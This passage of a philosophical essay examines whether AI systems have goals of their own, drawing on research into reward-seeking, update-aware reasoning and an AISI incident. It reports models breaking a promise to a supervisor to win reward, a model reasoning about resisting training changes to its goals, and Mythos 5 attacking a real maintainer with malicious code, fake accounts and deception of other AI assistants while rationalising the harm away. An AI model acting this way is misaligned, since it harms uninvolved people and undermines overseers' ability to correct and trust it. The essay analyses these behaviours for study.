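Of the candidates for the desired end, the outcome that best predicts a system's behaviour is the easiest to study from outside. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a way to measure it in 2024. On their definition, quoted in Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by supposing that it optimises that function. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but adds a numerical measure.

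MacDermott's measure allows for imperfect agents. For each level of success at a goal, it considers the most random behaviour that would achieve that level, which is why it is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It then asks how much better the best-fitting model of this kind predicts the system than guessing at random would. For a system that presses the right button nine times out of ten, the score for the goal of pressing right is

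0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

A system that always pressed right would score 1 bit, and one that pressed at random would score 0.

When only the right button gives a reward, both button-pressing systems also score 0.53 bits for the goal of getting reward. Now suppose that each button gives the reward half the time, and a message identifies the rewarded button each time. The predicting system still scores 0.53 bits. The habitual system presses the rewarded button only half the time, so its score drops to zero. As with the coin, the measure can distinguish the two goals only in situations where they require different actions.

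Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that isn't there. No path is better than another for getting cheese, so the mouse scores zero however hard it looks. Richard Taylor made the same objection to cybernetics, using the example of a knight who seeks the Holy Grail. One reply is to describe the maze as the mouse believes it to be, much as Ward and colleagues model an agent's own beliefs. But that requires knowing what the mouse believes, so the measure no longer relies on behaviour alone.

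Their objection about detail is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Each goal may predict its behaviour equally well, and we can always describe a more specific one. The calculation also becomes impractical when agents respond to one another. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially.

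Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not avoid these problems. Different systems might pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. A mouse might also find cheese by looking for something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies in the maze and not in the mouse. They cite research on real mice whose brains track progress through a task, and conclude that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

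They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two sorting tasks and tried to tell from each network's parameters which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about goals in larger systems, because the networks only sorted points into groups and so had no future result to represent. A method that fails on raw parameters might also succeed on a system's activity while it runs.

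Moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it, and further tests favoured the hypothesis that it had learned to move right over the hypothesis that it was heading for the wall. These are facts about the agent, whichever formal model we use, so Rajcic and Søgaard go too far in concluding that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. But such tests only choose between goals that someone has thought to compare, and they never show that the winning description is complete. Similarly, we can find out whether a person wants cheese or bread without knowing whether any cheese would do.

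### Reward as a present aim

Højmark and colleagues looked for the difference between the two button-pressing systems in real language models. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Telling a model in a prompt what its grader wants is an unreliable test, because models can be suspicious of such claims. Instead, they trained models further on invented news articles, textbooks and academic papers written as if a certain claim about the grader were true.

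The belief must change how the model acts, not just give it a fact to recite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that even a change in behaviour can be ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in code, to ordinary loops, and then starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too.

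To separate these explanations, the researchers made two copies of a model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions while the developer wants loops, and the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions. In a similar test, the habitual system would have no gap, while the predicting button-presser would have a gap of 80 percentage points, because it would press right 90% of the time under one belief and 10% under the other.

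Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. In one test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it could not finish its task without it. The paper reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing the task, but only 9% when they had said that it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

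This is good evidence that the model had come to aim at reward, as well as having been shaped by it. Both copies of the late version had been through the same reinforcement learning, so past rewards alone cannot explain why one broke its promise much more often than the other. The difference came from what each believed about the grader. This fits Davidson's account, in which a belief and a pro attitude together explain an action, since changing the belief changed the action.

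The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to favour a particular party, such as the user or the grader. On short programming tasks, the largest gaps favoured that party. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, the grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

The results do not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues say that a model might instead seek approval to protect some other objective, for example by avoiding changes to its parameters, and their definition deliberately covers both cases. The results also do not show how the model represents the goal internally. So far, evidence from inside models concerns awareness of graders more than the pursuit of reward. Højmark and colleagues cite a report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the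 model's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Another Anthropic report, on Fable 5, found that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior.

### When training enters the reasoning

A language model can also reason about what training will do to it. Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed this in transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, and describe it in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The model sometimes reasoned that if it did something misaligned now, training might reinforce the action and make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and took this into account when deciding what to do.

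Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. They had not tried to produce it, and the tests in which it appeared did not mention training or future models. It was rare, appearing in about one or two of every thousand runs, according to an Apollo announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Misaligned!*. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning from reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about oversight.

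A reward-seeker's end is reward, whereas in these transcripts GLM-5.3 treated its future behaviour as the result to secure or avoid, and reinforcement as an efficient cause of that behaviour. In principle, a model that reasons like this could give up reward now to keep its present goals. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could behave well during training just to stop training from changing them. In the examples they found, though, GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers intended.

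The transcripts show that GLM-5.3, unlike the habitual button-presser, can represent a future state of itself as something to bring about or prevent. This is part of having a represented end, but the transcripts do not show that the end moved the model to act. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often does not match its later actions, and that a model can act on beliefs it never writes down. Because this reasoning appeared in only one or two cases in a thousand, it is also unclear whether GLM-5.3 has a lasting aim or just sometimes produces this line of thought.

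The method of opposite beliefs could help settle this, since *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* notes that it is not limited to reward-seeking. Researchers could teach one copy of GLM-5.3 that developers will train future models on its answers, and another copy that developers will discard its answers. If the copies then acted differently in the same situation, the expected effects of training would be affecting the model's behaviour. If they acted alike, the reasoning in the transcripts might only accompany behaviour that has other causes, as the thoughts of Wittgenstein's leaves accompany their movement in the wind.

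## Are an artificial agent's ends its own?

A trained AI system might pursue an end that belongs to its developers or users rather than to the system itself. A guard dog and a burglar alarm both protect a house for its owner, but only the dog also has ends that nobody gave it, such as drinking when it is thirsty.

In *Physics* II.1, Aristotle contrasts things that exist by nature with things that people make. A natural thing has a source of change and rest in itself, so a seedling grows without anyone shaping it. A bed has no such source as a bed, and it can burn or rot only because it is wooden. Aristotle says that if someone buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not another bed.

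A bed is for sleeping on because a carpenter made it for that and people use it that way. This is an extrinsic end, one that a maker or user gives to a thing. Growing to maturity is an intrinsic end of a seedling, because the seedling has it by its own nature.

Some AI systems can alter their own code, but Aristotle's example of a doctor who cures himself suggests that this does not give them an inner source of change. The doctor and the patient are the same man, but he does not have medical skill by virtue of being a patient. Likewise, a program that rewrites itself could be an artefact that happens to be its own programmer.

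### Imposed ends and instrumental goals

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, treats AI systems as artefacts in Aristotle's sense. Their silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but people organise it through programming and training, and the resulting system's ends are extrinsic. These ends are also layered. Developers train a model for one purpose, a company builds a service on it for another, and the service's users have their own purposes, which may conflict with both.

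Fourie uses this account to explain instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve its other goals. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a capable system with almost any final goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, since both are useful for so many things. Fourie connects this with what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity in *Physics* II.9. A saw must be hard if it is to cut wood, so the smith has to make it of iron. This necessity comes from the saw's end, since nothing about iron requires it to become a saw.

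Suppose developers train a system to plan long projects, and a company runs it where computing power is scarce. The system may then have to get more computing power to finish a project, although nobody told it to.

Fourie traces other instrumental goals to chance. In an example adapted from Aristotle, a man goes to the market for vegetables and meets a debtor, who repays him. Both have reasons to be there, but neither came to meet the other. The training data, a user's request and an unfamiliar situation can similarly combine to produce behaviour that nobody planned. The agent that collected useless keys may be an example, since its habit came from training in mazes where keys happened to be scarce.

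Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals and cannot eliminate them as they would a software bug. This is too strong for goals that arise by hypothetical necessity, which depends on an end and circumstances that people can change. For example, Fourie suggests making systems plan over shorter periods, so that they have less need to acquire resources or protect themselves. Developers might well remove a particular instrumental goal from one system, even if they never rid all AI systems of such goals.

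A system also need not pursue everything its end requires. A saw must be hard, but the smith makes it hard, and the saw does not aim at hardness. Similarly, a model must keep running to finish a job, but technicians can keep it running while the model does nothing to protect itself. Many instrumental goals are useful but not required, as when more computing power would only speed up a project. Even when an end does require some forbidden means, a system can give up and report that it has failed.

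Experiments at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, show how differently systems can behave when given the same task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts on the permitted target had failed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead of attacking that target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

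The task alone therefore did not make the attack inevitable, but a rate of zero does not show that developers have eliminated the tendency. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, and Anthropic's newer models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct.

Fourie's conclusion is more convincing for goals that arise by chance, because nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. Still, developers can weaken such a goal once they find it, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin in a few training levels.

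Hypothetical necessity applies to natural things as well as artifacts. Teeth must be hard if an animal is to chew, just as a saw must be hard if it is to cut. We therefore can't infer from a system's instrumental goals whether its final end is intrinsic or extrinsic.

### Human goals and kinds of agency

Popa argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that human goals are part of what makes an AI system an agent. Popa adopts an account of minimal agency on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them on its own, according to a goal or norm. An AI system can meet these conditions, but people supply the goal. The system sets only sub-goals that serve this goal, so the goal "does not belong to the AI itself".

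Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the information is unclear, the program overestimates the risk that the user will harm herself. To understand why, we have to look beyond the program's calculations to its designers, who want to encourage people to seek help.

This approach also keeps people responsible for what learning systems do. Suppose a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, and knocks the child over. Some philosophers would say nobody is responsible, because nobody programmed that behaviour. Popa replies that the robot served its makers' goal but broke a safety norm that they should have built into it.

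Popa's account is a good guide to where to look when something goes wrong, but it is less helpful about what a system is pursuing. Popa can say that the CoinRun agent failed to serve its designers' goal when it ran past the coin. But running right was not their goal, and once the coin had moved, it was not a sub-goal that served theirs. If running right was an end at all, it is hard to see how it could have been the designers'.

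Responsibility and ownership of ends can also come apart in law. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations:

| Combination | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult person | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
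| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation with moral duties | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system as a moral agent | Controversial |

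Legal agency is the ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting. Corporations have it, and courts do not first ask whether a corporation's ends are its own. Fourie suggests we might consider giving legal agency to some AI systems when nobody can trace their actions to a particular human decision. Developers and owners would still be responsible. Moral agency depends on an agent's inner motives, so whether the agent's ends are its own matters more there. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system qualifies as a moral agent.

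### Where an end comes from

Popa contrasts AI systems with organisms, whose goals come from nature and nurture rather than from a designer. But people do not choose most of their starting ends either. Natural selection gave them thirst and a fear of falling, and upbringing can be as deliberate as any training program. Suppose a couple raise their daughter to take over the family farm. If she runs it at forty because she cares about it, running the farm is her end, even though her parents gave it to her. Aristotle thought that people become brave through habits that others train into them, but he did not conclude that their courage belongs to their teachers.

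Popa could answer that the daughter already had ends, such as food, comfort and affection, when her parents began shaping her, whereas developers start with a network that wants nothing. That difference is real, but it concerns what the daughter is like, not where her interest in farming came from. If lightning produced an exact copy of her, as it does of Davidson in his story, the copy would have no parents, yet running the farm would seem to be as much the copy's own end as the daughter's.

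A person's ends might be her own because she is a living thing that keeps itself going, which is where organisational accounts locate intrinsic ends. Fourie's typology paper summarises a demanding version from enactivism, a school that bases agency on the organisation of living things. On this view, an agent must set its own boundary, have norms that come from the conditions of its own survival, and actively regulate its dealings with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros, whom Fourie cites, conclude that current language models are not agents by this standard. A model's parameters survive because people store them, and fixing a user's code does nothing to maintain them.

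Self-maintenance would show that a thing has some ends of its own, but not which ones. A farmer's body gives her an interest in eating, but not in farming. A model that earned money to pay for its servers would maintain itself to some degree, but the code it wrote for customers might still serve only their ends. And a hunger striker's protest is her own end even though it may kill her.

The ability to revise an end seems closer to what makes it the agent's own. The farmer can ask whether the farm is worth the work, and sell it if she decides it isn't. This ability matters even if she never uses it. The agent has to make the change for a reason, so it doesn't count if a blow to the head ends the farmer's interest in farming, or if developers retrain a model to do something else. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about what kind of agent it wanted to be, which would be a step in this direction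 if that reasoning affects what the model does.

An agent's reason to give up one end must come from something else it cares about or thinks good. The farmer might sell because she has come to value time with her children more. The ability to revise an end therefore depends on the ability to act on one's own judgement of the good.

### The attack on the maintainer

In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated computer network. When its first attempts failed, the model turned to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed and that the test ran without the safeguards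 used on Anthropic's general-release models.

In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why the model did this. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the experiments in detail. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 clarifications to it, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet.

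They then let the model continue from each edited summary in some runs, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the results of its actions. In other runs from the same summaries, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 became more likely than not to answer that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 clarifications it attacked in every run. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said attacking would harm a real person. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

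This could be weakness of will, in which someone acts against her own judgement of what is best. A smoker who has decided to quit may light a cigarette while thinking that she shouldn't. For Mythos 5 to be like her, it would have to hold its judgement at the time of the attack, but the researchers obtained that judgement by asking for it in a separate run. In the runs where models attacked, they often did not mention harm at all, and explicit reasoning about it appeared in 11% to 57% of these runs, depending on the model.

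When models did consider harm, they often added that the people or the surroundings were simulated, whereas the smoker does not persuade herself that the cigarette is imaginary. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it usually took the project's file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. It also sometimes argued that no proper exercise would authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise, but this assumes that the exercise called for the attack.

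The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Even with all 16 clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 gave this answer more often the longer it worked on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If they are right, this is more like self-deception than weakness of will, because the model's aim was shaping the judgement that should have been guiding it.

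Self-deception does not explain the runs in which a model never considered harm. In its analysis of other incidents, Anthropic distinguishes biased reasoning about whether a target is real from recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The runs with no thought of harm look reckless, although a model's written reasoning may omit some of what affects its behaviour.

A second possibility is that Mythos 5 reached a verdict when asked, but the verdict did not influence its action. Similarly, Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a person who gives in to appetite may have the relevant knowledge without using it, as a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles. The researchers suggest that training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. On this reading, the model could identify the attack as harmful,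 but nothing in the task prompted it to make that assessment.

Researchers could test this by asking the question during the task and leaving the model's answer in its record. If the model then stopped attacking, it had probably not been taking that verdict into account when it acted. If it kept attacking despite having its answer available, that would be better evidence of weakness of will, or of an answer that had no influence on the model.

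The last possibility is that the model made no evaluation. "This would harm a real person" might be just a sentence that training had taught it to produce. Even if it understood the sentence, it could have recognised that the action was harmful without judging it bad. The invalid justifications are evidence against this reading, because someone indifferent to harming strangers has no need to show that a stranger is imaginary. But they don't rule it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning towards whatever conclusion allowed the model to finish its task. A model could learn to reason this way without caring about strangers.

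The results are best explained by a verdict that played no part in the action, since this accounts for both the good answers and the many attacks without any thought of harm. If so, Mythos 5 was not acting on its own judgement of the good in these runs, but that alone does not show that it can't. People often fail to consult their judgement, and their ends are still their own because their judgement guides them often enough at other times.

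When the researchers added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. The prohibition had a large effect, while 16 clarifications about the maintainer had none. We would expect this if the model took its ends from its instructions and not from a view of what is good. The evidence is not decisive, because the prohibition appeared in a summary of the model's own work, and the model may not have read it as an order.

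Other models gave better reasons for holding back in the 100 simulated challenges. Anthropic's Opus 5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful. But the researchers counted these two reasons as one category, though only harm is a reason that does not depend on instructions. To find out whether a model acts on its own judgement of the good, they would need to simulate an attack that the model's instructions allow but that would hurt someone.
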